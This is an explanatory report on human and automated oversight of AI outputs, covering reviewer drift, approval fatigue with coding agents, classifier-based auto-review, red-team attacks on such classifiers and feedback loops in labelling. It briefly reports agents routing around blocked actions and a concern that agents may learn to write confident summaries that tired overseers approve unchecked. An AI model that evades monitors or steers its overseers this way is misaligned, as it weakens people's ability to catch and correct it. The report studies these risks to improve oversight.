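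Reviewers' standards may shift less, or more slowly, at work than in the laboratory. The experiments cut the share of bad items within minutes, usually from 50%, whereas in a real queue it may take months to fall from 20% to 5%. Reviewers also usually have a written policy and colleagues to ask. The students who judged dots had neither, and little depended on their answers. But shifts at work could also be larger, because reviewers do the job for years and Wolfe's study lasted only six days. The experiments are good evidence that a criterion can move while sensitivity stays the same, but they don't show how far a particular team's criterion will move, and they don't always show in which direction.

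### Standards that change with the outputs

The reviewers' standards discussed so far are cutoffs on a single scale, such as how blue or how ethical something is. People who judge a language model's outputs may also change their minds about what to look for.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed reviewers' standards shifting while testing a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on AI outputs. The user writes down criteria and grades some outputs, and the tool searches for checks that agree with the grades. Nine industry practitioners tried it. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were by grading. They added criteria when they saw kinds of errors they had not anticipated, and reinterpreted existing ones based on what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues called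 this *criteria drift*.

Reviewers' standards shift partly because reviewers learn, which a company should want. Suppose a reviewer of customer letters notices on Wednesday that some of them promise refunds the company does not give, and begins to reject those. The standard has improved since Monday. But a reviewer may also reject the first letter that leaves out the customer's reference number and approve the fiftieth, because nearly all the letters leave it out and nobody has complained. That reviewer has adjusted the standard to match what the model usually produces. In both cases, an engineer who combines Monday's and Friday's labels to choose a cut-off for human review will be mixing two standards.

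Criteria drift also limits written policies. If some criteria become clear only after people have seen the outputs, nobody can write a complete policy before launch, and a new model that makes new kinds of errors will require new criteria. The study, which had nine participants, shows that such changes happen, but not how common they are or how long they continue once a reviewer knows the job.

### Routing by the reviewer's current reliability

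If reviewers change, the pipeline could account for that when deciding what to send them. Mou and colleagues, who proposed giving the routing model a running record of the expert's results, tested two ways of accounting for such changes. Both compare the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's at that moment. One learns a separate routing rule for each position in a session, such as the thirtieth image. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, and updates its estimate whenever it learns whether the expert was right.

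They compared both with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time, on three tasks. The figures below are for the recurrent version.

| Task | Where the expert's drift came from | Ordinary method | With drift tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting small photographs | Accuracy curves of three real crowd-workers | 90.4% to 93.9% correct | 93.7% to 94.8% correct |
| Chest X-rays, general group | Pattern from a study of tired radiology residents, amplified | AUC 0.792 | AUC 0.836 |
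| Hate speech in tweets | Three invented curves | 90.7% to 93.0% correct | 92.1% to 93.9% correct |

The experts in these tests were simulated. For the photographs, Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' actual answers, 200 from each, in their original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, close to those in the simulation, although the smallest could be due to chance. Only in this part of the study did both the answers and the drift come from real people.

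Mou and colleagues chose those three people from a group of 18 workers, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. Half of the 18 had failed the dataset's attention checks. For the X-rays, realistic drift was too small to change the routing decisions, so they enlarged it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they describe as a stress test. The results therefore show that tracking an expert's reliability helps when that reliability changes a lot, but they don't show whether most reviewers change enough for tracking to matter.

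Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Without feedback on whether the expert had been right, the recurrent version's results on photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points in the test of a temporary lapse. A company whose reviewers tire at the same time every afternoon could probably get much of the benefit from the time of day alone.

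The method also tracks the expert's accuracy rather than their criterion. In a queue where 5% of items are bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 is right 84% of the time, while one who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time. A system that counted only correct decisions would send more cases to the second reviewer, who catches no errors. To avoid this, the company would have to count misses and false alarms separately and weight each by the harm it does.

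If a system stops sending cases to a reviewer it has rated unreliable, it gets no more results from that reviewer and cannot detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that the classifier takes over more cases when the reviewer seems less reliable, which reduces human oversight if the classifier is wrong as well. The escalation rate then falls because of a change in the reviewers, even though the outputs have not improved.

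## Coding agents and the users who loosen their approval rules

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so many agents escalate actions to the user for review before taking them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the manual mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

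Unless an employer has locked the settings, the person who approves a coding agent's actions can also change the rules for when approval is needed. A Claude Code user can answer a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", whereas investigators at a bank can't switch off the rule that sends them alerts. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes rules that users can write to let certain commands run without approval. A user annoyed by the prompts can therefore stop them in seconds, without anyone else agreeing or knowing.

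### How the rules loosen

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may have been changing a default they never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions within five months are also unusually heavy users, who may have disliked approval prompts from the start.

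Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

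Users had loosened their rules further by August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost anything because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off.

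The problem occurs in more than one product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work on OpenAI's agent Codex, report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

Rules like these are partly deliberate and partly the result of drift. A developer who lets an agent run Python without approval may be thinking of one harmless test script, but the rule covers every Python script the agent writes, on later tasks and with later models, until someone deletes it. The developer probably never decided that all those later scripts should run without review. A team can keep its settings under version control, which records who added each rule and when, but also applies one developer's broad rule to everyone else.

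### Whether users still read the prompts

Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the August report. Anthropic attributes much of this to *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

However, a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it checks. Anthropic also points out that users do push back on some things, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

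Surveys give more direct evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. Just under half believed they read requests carefully.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, but the difference was not reliable. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the approval prompts that remained, and did not use more safeguards to compensate. Among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% often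 approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people may well understate their carelessness. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no equivalent of a bank's below-threshold tests for checking what they had let their agents do.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

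Anthropic's August report includes an experiment on what people approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

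The comparison was with *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, checks actions in the user's place. From Anthropic's totals one can work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers would have added little as a second check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

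Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue. It also fits laboratory searches in which people miss rare targets, since a dangerous command may be the only one among dozens of safe ones. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

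*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if attention does run out, asking users for approval more often can make them less safe. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come anywhere. If users have a 17% chance of catching it in the first half and a 5% chance in the second, their overall chance is 11%. If a filter instead shows them only the 20 riskiest commands, and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, their overall chance is about 15% because they are still fresh.

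Asking for approval is also less worthwhile when users read the prompts poorly. Suppose that reading a prompt takes ten seconds and a wrecked database takes two working days, or 57,600 seconds, to repair. By the cost rule, a perfect reader should check any kind of command that wrecks the database at least once in 5,760 times. Someone who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands should check only those that wreck it at least once in about 780 times. A user who reads prompts poorly therefore has a reason to want fewer of them. Developers at work have a further reason, since they spend the ten seconds but their employer owns the database.

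### How far the result carries

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. In Salerno's survey, 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Each tester also faced only one planted command, chosen to be clearly dangerous. Real mistakes by agents often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal, which makes them harder to spot. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

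The experiment did not compare false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff in March. However, Anthropic was studying its own product just before making it the default.

Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode ones, auto mode would have more harmful sessions per 100,000 (72, compared with 63 in manual mode). Users also choose their mode, and may base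 that choice on how risky the project is.

Outsiders have been more cautious. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't make people safe, but notes the remaining 11% and asks for more independent confirmation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had stress-tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17%.

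Anthropic compares auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. In March, the company wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment is strong evidence that a classifier catches blatant dangers that people miss when they click through prompts out of habit, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with a careful engineer working on a system they know well.

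### When a classifier defines the exception

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Claude Code still allows some actions without checking, such as file reads and edits inside the project, and sends the rest to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which might bias it towards approval. A fast first pass tends to block, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. In the March tests, adding the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed dangers from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic has therefore chosen a balance between false alarms and missed dangers that manual mode left to each user.

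Most blocked actions never reach a person. The classifier returns a reason and the agent looks for a safer approach, but it may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Codex works similarly. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits the damage a command can do. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in three. The user was therefore asked about 0.03% of all actions, compared with 7.2% if a person had been asked about all 720.

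Cursor, another coding tool, has also made automated review the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These percentages can't be compared directly, because a chat can contain many actions and the classifier reviews only a small share of them. They also don't show how many dangerous actions got through.

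A classifier's definition of an exception can shift as well:

- Cursor's engineers changed their policy as they learned what agents do, and then had to relabel their test cases. Otherwise, they would have been testing the classifier against an outdated idea of risk.
- The same case sometimes got different answers on repeated runs. Gomes and McPeak give the example of six approvals and four blocks, which they took as a sign that the policy or prompt was too vague.
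- After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more context. On new attacks, it caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

The Apollo result is an improvement, but some actions that the old version blocked would now run. A developer who adds a rule changes the criteria on one computer or for one team, while an edit to Anthropic's fixed instructions can change them for everyone who uses the classifier. However, engineers can run two versions of a classifier on the same cases and count the differences, which is much harder to do with thousands of people clicking "approve".

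Users can still loosen auto mode by adding to its list of trusted systems or to its exceptions. Auto mode ignores their broadest earlier approval rules, such as those for Python, but leaves them in the settings file. Those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In their account, users have their own work to finish while they judge a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations. Most of these decisions are routine, so users come to make them quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to careful analysis when a decision matters. They also get less practice at the work itself, so over time they become less able to recognise a bad step.

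The automated check caught 937 dangerous commands, while the testers caught 143. This supports the paper's diagnosis, since people did very badly at approving single actions, but it casts doubt on some of the remedies, such as the enforced breaks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If the testers' decline was due to fatigue, breaks might have brought their catch rate back to 17%, still far below the automated check's 89%.

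The experiment left other proposals untested. One is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes together. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage more when they can judge something as a whole. Another is to separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it, which a developer working alone cannot do.

Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Testers got worse within a session but might recover after a night's sleep, and much of the paper's evidence for longer-term decline comes from other uses of AI and from older kinds of automation. The question matters more as classifiers take over routine approvals, because users then have less practice and review only the few cases the software can't decide.

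Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired users approve without checking carefully. Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

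## How reviewer decisions feed back into the model

Companies retrain their models to keep up with change, often on the decisions reviewers have made since the last training. The model therefore helps choose its own training data, because it selects the items people review and their decisions become the labels used to retrain it. The retrained model then selects the next items, so an error anywhere in this cycle can grow with each round.

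### Selective labels

Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Argo-Bench* that undetected fraud leaves no label. To count it anyway, they simulated a food delivery company and planted all the fraud themselves. A real company knows the truth only about the items its reviewers opened, and has to decide what to do with the rest.

Engineers can leave unreviewed items out of the training data, in which case the model learns only from items that an earlier model flagged. Or they can label unreviewed items as correct, which gives the model plenty of ordinary cases but also labels every missed error as correct.

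More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves this by comparing two hypothetical worlds, one in which all of the payments that were approved automatically today and whose outcomes are still unknown are fraudulent, and one in which none are. The company's records so far are identical in both worlds, so it cannot use them to work out which one it is in. Even random audits only measure past risk, because labels take time to arrive, so the company also has to assume some limit on how fast the risk can have changed since.

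### Three rounds of retraining

Suppose the company in the earlier examples handles 1,000 transfers a day to newly opened accounts, and 100 of them are fraudulent. The model was trained on few such transfers and scores them at 4% on average. Some score higher because of details unrelated to fraud, such as the time of day, and 20% of the 1,000 pass the 5% cut-off. Suppose also that the share reviewed is always five times the average score, that reviewers make no mistakes, and that engineers count unreviewed transfers as good.

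| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Transfers reviewed per day | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Frauds found | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Frauds missed | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Queue precision for these transfers | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fraud rate in the training data | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

In round 1, reviewers find 20 frauds, so the training data contain 20 frauds in 1,000 transfers. The retrained model learns a fraud rate of 2%, although the true rate is 10%, and sends half as many transfers to review. Reviewers then find half as many frauds, which seems to confirm that the risk is low. By round 3, the company spends $100 a day reviewing these transfers and loses $3,800 to the frauds it misses, while reviewing all 1,000 would cost $2,000. The reviewers have made no mistakes, and the queue looks no worse than before.

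Whether the score falls or recovers depends on a simple comparison. If r is the true fraud rate and s is the share reviewed, then

new average score = r × s

The score rises when r × s is larger than the old score. Here r × s is 10% × 20%, or 2%, which is less than the old score of 4%, so the score falls. If people had reviewed 60% of the transfers in round 1 instead of 20%, the training data would have shown a rate of 6%, and the next model would have sent more of them to review.

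The company may also hear about fraud from its customers. If they report a share m of the missed frauds before each retraining, the formula becomes

new average score = r × [s + (1 − s) × m]

In the example, the score rises after round 1 if customers report more than a quarter of the missed frauds. If they report half, it climbs to about 6.7% and stays there. This is still below the true 10% because unreported frauds keep entering the data as good transfers.

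Leaving the unreviewed transfers out of the training data would work better here. Reviewers found 20 frauds in 200 transfers, so the next model would learn the correct rate of 10% after one round. This works only because the company reviewed some of these transfers and they were typical of the rest. If none had scored above 5%, the company would have had no labels for them.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) addresses this second problem for insurers, who typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. The paper shows that an insurer can update its model with the usual formulas, as if it had picked the claims at random, provided that its choice depends only on what it has already observed. However, the insurer can still keep investigating the same sort of claim and never collect the data that would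 correct its predictions for other claims.

Researchers have proposed drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk, so that a claim scored at 10% is ten times as likely to be investigated as one scored at 1%. In their simulations, always investigating the riskiest claims could leave the model with wrong parameters indefinitely, while the random draw appeared to find the right ones. They conjecture the general condition for this but do not prove it. With the random draw, investigators also spend some of their time on claims that are probably honest.

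Such a loop can therefore correct itself if every kind of item keeps producing enough true labels, from reviewers or from people outside the company. Exclusions and caps can keep some kinds of items from producing enough labels, as U.S. Bank's 90-day rule did for accounts with a recent alert.

### Two kinds of label in card fraud

Card payments are a good place to study this loop because customers eventually report much of the fraud that investigators miss. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes how labels reach such a system. Every day a classifier ranks the transactions, and investigators phone the cardholders about the riskiest ones. Their findings are the only labels that come back quickly. All other transactions count as genuine if the customer has not complained after a set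 time. The researchers called the exchange between the classifier and the investigators the *alert–feedback interaction*, because the classifier's alerts determine which recent labels it gets back.

They tested it on real online payments by European cardholders. One dataset held 21.8 million transactions from September 2013 to January 2014, and the other held 7.6 million from the late summer and autumn of 2014. About 0.2% were fraudulent. The simulated investigators could check 100 alerts a day, and labels for the other transactions arrived after seven days.

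The usual approach is to put all the labels into one training set. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the past week's investigated alerts and another on 16 days of delayed labels, then averaged the two risk estimates. The table shows the share of the 100 daily alerts that were fraudulent.

| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated alerts only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
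| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both in one training set | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Two classifiers, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Keeping the alert labels separate from the delayed labels raised precision by 13.4 percentage points in the first dataset and 9.8 in the second. A version that trained a new classifier for each day of delayed labels gained 12.8 and 11.8 points. Separation helps partly because a week of alerts gives 700 labels, while 16 days of transactions give more than 2.5 million, so the most recent information has little influence in a single training set. A classifier also learns from the alerts to tell fraud from honest payments that look like fraud, and from the delayed labels what ordinary payments look like.

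In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 54.8 million transactions spread over ten months. Precision was 77% with separate classifiers and 61% with a single training set. They also included an ideal classifier that no company could have, because it was trained on the correct label of every transaction in the past week.

The classifier trained only on investigated alerts beat this ideal at selecting transactions for the review queue, with a precision of 73% against 63%. It was much worse at ranking all transactions, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.96. Training on reviewed items had made it good at sorting suspicious payments but poor at judging the rest, which nobody checks. A company that measures only queue precision would miss this weakness.

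A standard correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the items that were least likely to be selected. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the alerts, precision fell from 73% to 68%. The items most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the examples the classifier needed. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of fraud that never appears among the alerts.

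In both studies, the delayed labels limit the feedback loop because they cover every transaction, whether or not the model flagged it. Many other pipelines have no labels with such full coverage. For example, a customer who gets a letter with the wrong refund amount may complain if the amount is too low, but probably not if it is too high.

### Labels that arrive late

Delayed labels show what fraud looked like some time ago. Chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a disputed card payment, can arrive months after the transaction, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026). *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes investigations that take weeks to months to produce labels, and the labels stay incomplete because investigators can cover only some cases.

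*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) measured how much delayed confirmation matters when criminals work in groups. In its test data, 78% of fraud rings' transactions took place before any institution had confirmed the ring existed. The share rose to 89% if confirmation took another seven days. Even perfect sharing of confirmed cases would come too late for most of that fraud, and a model retrained on confirmed cases has the same problem.

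Before the labels come in, engineers can try to estimate how far a model has deteriorated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses one such method, developed on Mastercard data, and considers its monthly estimates too coarse for daily or weekly decisions.

### Whether exploration pays

If the loop gives the model too little information about low-scoring items, an obvious remedy is to reserve some reviews for them. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tried this on 12 million card transactions over 60 days. Investigators could check 100 transactions a day. The baseline used all 100 checks on the highest-scoring transactions, while the alternatives used five of them for exploration.

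Choosing the five exploratory transactions each day at random made precision among the day's top 100 significantly worse than the baseline, probably because fraud is so rare. At a rate of about 0.2%, five random checks a day would find, on average, less than one fraud in 60 days. Choosing the transactions the model was least sure about did no better. In a related test on cards, only 0.35% of those scored near 50% were fraudulent.

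Carcillo and colleagues got their best results from a strategy that looks dangerous in the three-round example. Each day they took 1,000 random unreviewed transactions, labelled them all as genuine without checking, and added them to the training data. Precision rose by 5.84%, though the paper does not make clear whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. A second measure, which covers detection at every possible cut-off, improved by a similar amount.

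The two results are compatible. When one unreviewed transaction in 500 is fraudulent, labelling 1,000 of them as genuine creates about two wrong labels and 998 right ones, and the model can learn from the right ones what normal payments look like. In the example, 80 of the 800 unreviewed transfers were fraudulent, or one in 10. Counting unreviewed items as good is therefore reasonable on average but harmful for any group in which errors are common, and if that group is small, an average over all transactions will barely reflect the harm.

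The experiment also judged every strategy by the labels in the dataset, which marked a fraudulent transaction as genuine if neither the payment company nor the cardholder had noticed the fraud. A strategy that found such fraud would have got no credit. The study does show convincingly that a handful of random checks a day is too few to teach a model about rare fraud. Whether the same checks are enough to estimate how much fraud the system misses depends on how the company draws the sample.

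Dal Pozzolo and colleagues are sceptical about exploration for a more practical reason. They argue that investigators who can make only a few calls a day would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. If so, somebody has to reserve time for those checks, because the team's incentives discourage them.

### Reviewers who lean towards the score

Reviewers often see the model's score while they decide, and it can influence them to label an item incorrectly. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the score appears next to the transaction on the investigator's screen. This probably does little harm in card fraud, because the investigator then phones the cardholder, who knows whether the payment was genuine. A reviewer who has to judge whether a letter is misleading or a post is hateful has no similar way to check the answer.

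*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a controlled experiment to measure how strong this influence can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
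|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists somewhat less, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those images right. The size of the effect may differ in other work. These readers chose among several neighbouring categories, where a small influence can change the answer, and ten correct suggestions in a row had given them a reason to trust the system. Still, a team that uses such ratings as labels would train its next model partly on the current model's mistakes.

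At launch, 2,000 of the 3,000 escalated items in the company's queue have scores between 5% and 20%, and 200 of those 2,000 are wrong. Suppose reviewers check these items less carefully because the scores are low, and approve half of the errors. The labels then record 100 errors in 2,000 items, or 5%, while the average score was 10%, so the model appears to overstate the risk twofold. An engineer corrects the scores, the average for these items falls to 5%, and many of them drop below the cut-off, so reviewers stop seeing similar items.

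This error is harder to find than a missing label because the item has a label and a person has signed it. Checking the model against reviewers' decisions hides the error further, since the model seems more accurate the more closely reviewers follow its score. A moderation system that matches new posts against ones reviewers have already judged can also copy the error to new posts. To measure how much the score influences reviewers, a team can have reviewers who don't see it judge some items a second time, then compare the answers.

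### Interventions that remove the outcome

Some models learn from later outcomes instead of reviewers' verdicts. If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the record shows a warning followed by no harm, just as it would after a false alarm.

Suppose a hospital model scores a group of patients at 20% risk of deteriorating, which is right if nobody intervenes. Staff give extra care to anyone scored at 15% or more, which prevents half of the cases. Only 10% of the patients deteriorate, so the retrained model scores similar patients at 10%. Staff no longer give them extra care, and 20% deteriorate. The next retraining returns the score to 20%, and the cycle repeats. In every round, the model fits its training data correctly but its prediction is wrong.

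Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its general form. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. Retraining then means choosing the parameters that fit the data produced under the previous ones:

θ_new = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_old)

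A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the world reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The hospital's 15% threshold violates this condition because a tiny change in the score can switch the extra care on or off for the whole group.

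Suppose instead that staff respond in proportion to the score. At a score of 20% they still prevent half of the cases, but at 10% they prevent only a quarter. Successive retrainings then give scores of 20%, 10%, 15%, 12.5% and so on, which settle at about 13.3%. At that point the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, since 13.3% of the patients do deteriorate. But their risk without extra care is still 20%, and a manager who mistook the score for that risk might cut the care that is lowering it.

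Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated how large such effects could be in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They simulated the use of prediction models on records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems, varying how well the treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the model. After a single retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms. When the hospital introduced the mortality model after a kidney-injury model was already in use, the loss in specificity was 8% to 15%, because the older model had changed the outcomes used to train the new one. These simulated losses depend on how effective the treatment is and on whether staff follow the model, since a model that staff ignore has no effect on outcomes, good or bad.

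Fraud systems that block payments automatically face the same difficulty. As Tax and colleagues explain, a blocked payment is only suspected fraud, because nobody can find out whether the customer would have disputed it. Some online businesses therefore let through a small random share of payments regardless of their fraud scores, accepting some fraud in exchange for unbiased labels. A hospital cannot ethically withhold care to get such labels, but it can record which patients got extra care and why, so that engineers don't mistake a prevented case for a false alarm.

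When a reviewer corrects an AI output before it takes effect, the error never causes a complaint, but the reviewer's finding records it. In most review pipelines, engineers can keep this information simply by training on the finding. If they train on complaints alone, each error that a reviewer catches enters the data as a correct output, and the model gradually learns to clear the kinds of items that reviewers are best at fixing.

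## Review thresholds in content moderation

In most of the pipelines described so far, the software either lets an output through or sends it to a person. On a large social platform, the software can also remove a post by itself, so the escalation criteria include two cut-offs. The platform removes posts that score above the upper cut-off, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes this as existing practice.

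The cost rule can produce both cut-offs. Here c_w is the cost of leaving up a post that breaks the rules, and c_f is the cost of removing an innocent one. If reviewers are always right, a post with probability p of breaking the rules should go to a person when

c_r / c_w ≤ p ≤ 1 − c_r / c_f

If a review costs $2, a missed violation $40 and a wrongful removal $20, people should review posts with a 5% to 90% chance of breaking the rules. If the platform doubles the cost it assigns to a wrongful removal, the upper cut-off rises to 95%. Posts between 90% and 95% then go to reviewers instead of being removed automatically. If no reviewer is free, those posts stay up, although more than nine in ten of them break the rules.

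Posts can also reach a reviewer regardless of their score, when a reader reports a post that the software left up or an author appeals a removal. Authors usually notice when their posts disappear, so wrongful removals produce complaints, but a harmful post may never be reported if the only people who see it like it.

Human reviewers check only a small part of what users post. In December 2021, reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checked more than two million items a day, according to *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022). There were about 15,000 reviewers, so each checked roughly 130 items a day. Lykouris and Weng cite a figure of 60 billion Facebook posts a month in 2023, or about two billion a day.

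### How platforms measure what they miss

The number of posts a platform removes is a poor measure of how much harmful content it has. As *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out, removals of hate speech can go up because there is more hate speech, because moderators are doing more, or because the policy has changed. Some platforms therefore also publish *prevalence*, which Meta's *Prevalence* defines as the estimated share of views that were of violating content:

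prevalence = views of violating content / all views

Facebook (2019) compared measuring the prevalence of policy-violating content to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same definition of prevalence at Pinterest, for one policy on one day.

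Meta draws a sample of views, and reviewers label the content in each one. Sometimes two people label an item and a third settles any disagreement. Meta publishes a 95% confidence interval, such as 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000. With a simple random sample, a range that narrow would take about 730,000 labelled views. For certain types of violation, Meta therefore samples more heavily where violations are more likely and corrects for this in the estimate. For the rarest types, it can give only an upper limit. The estimates exclude private messages.

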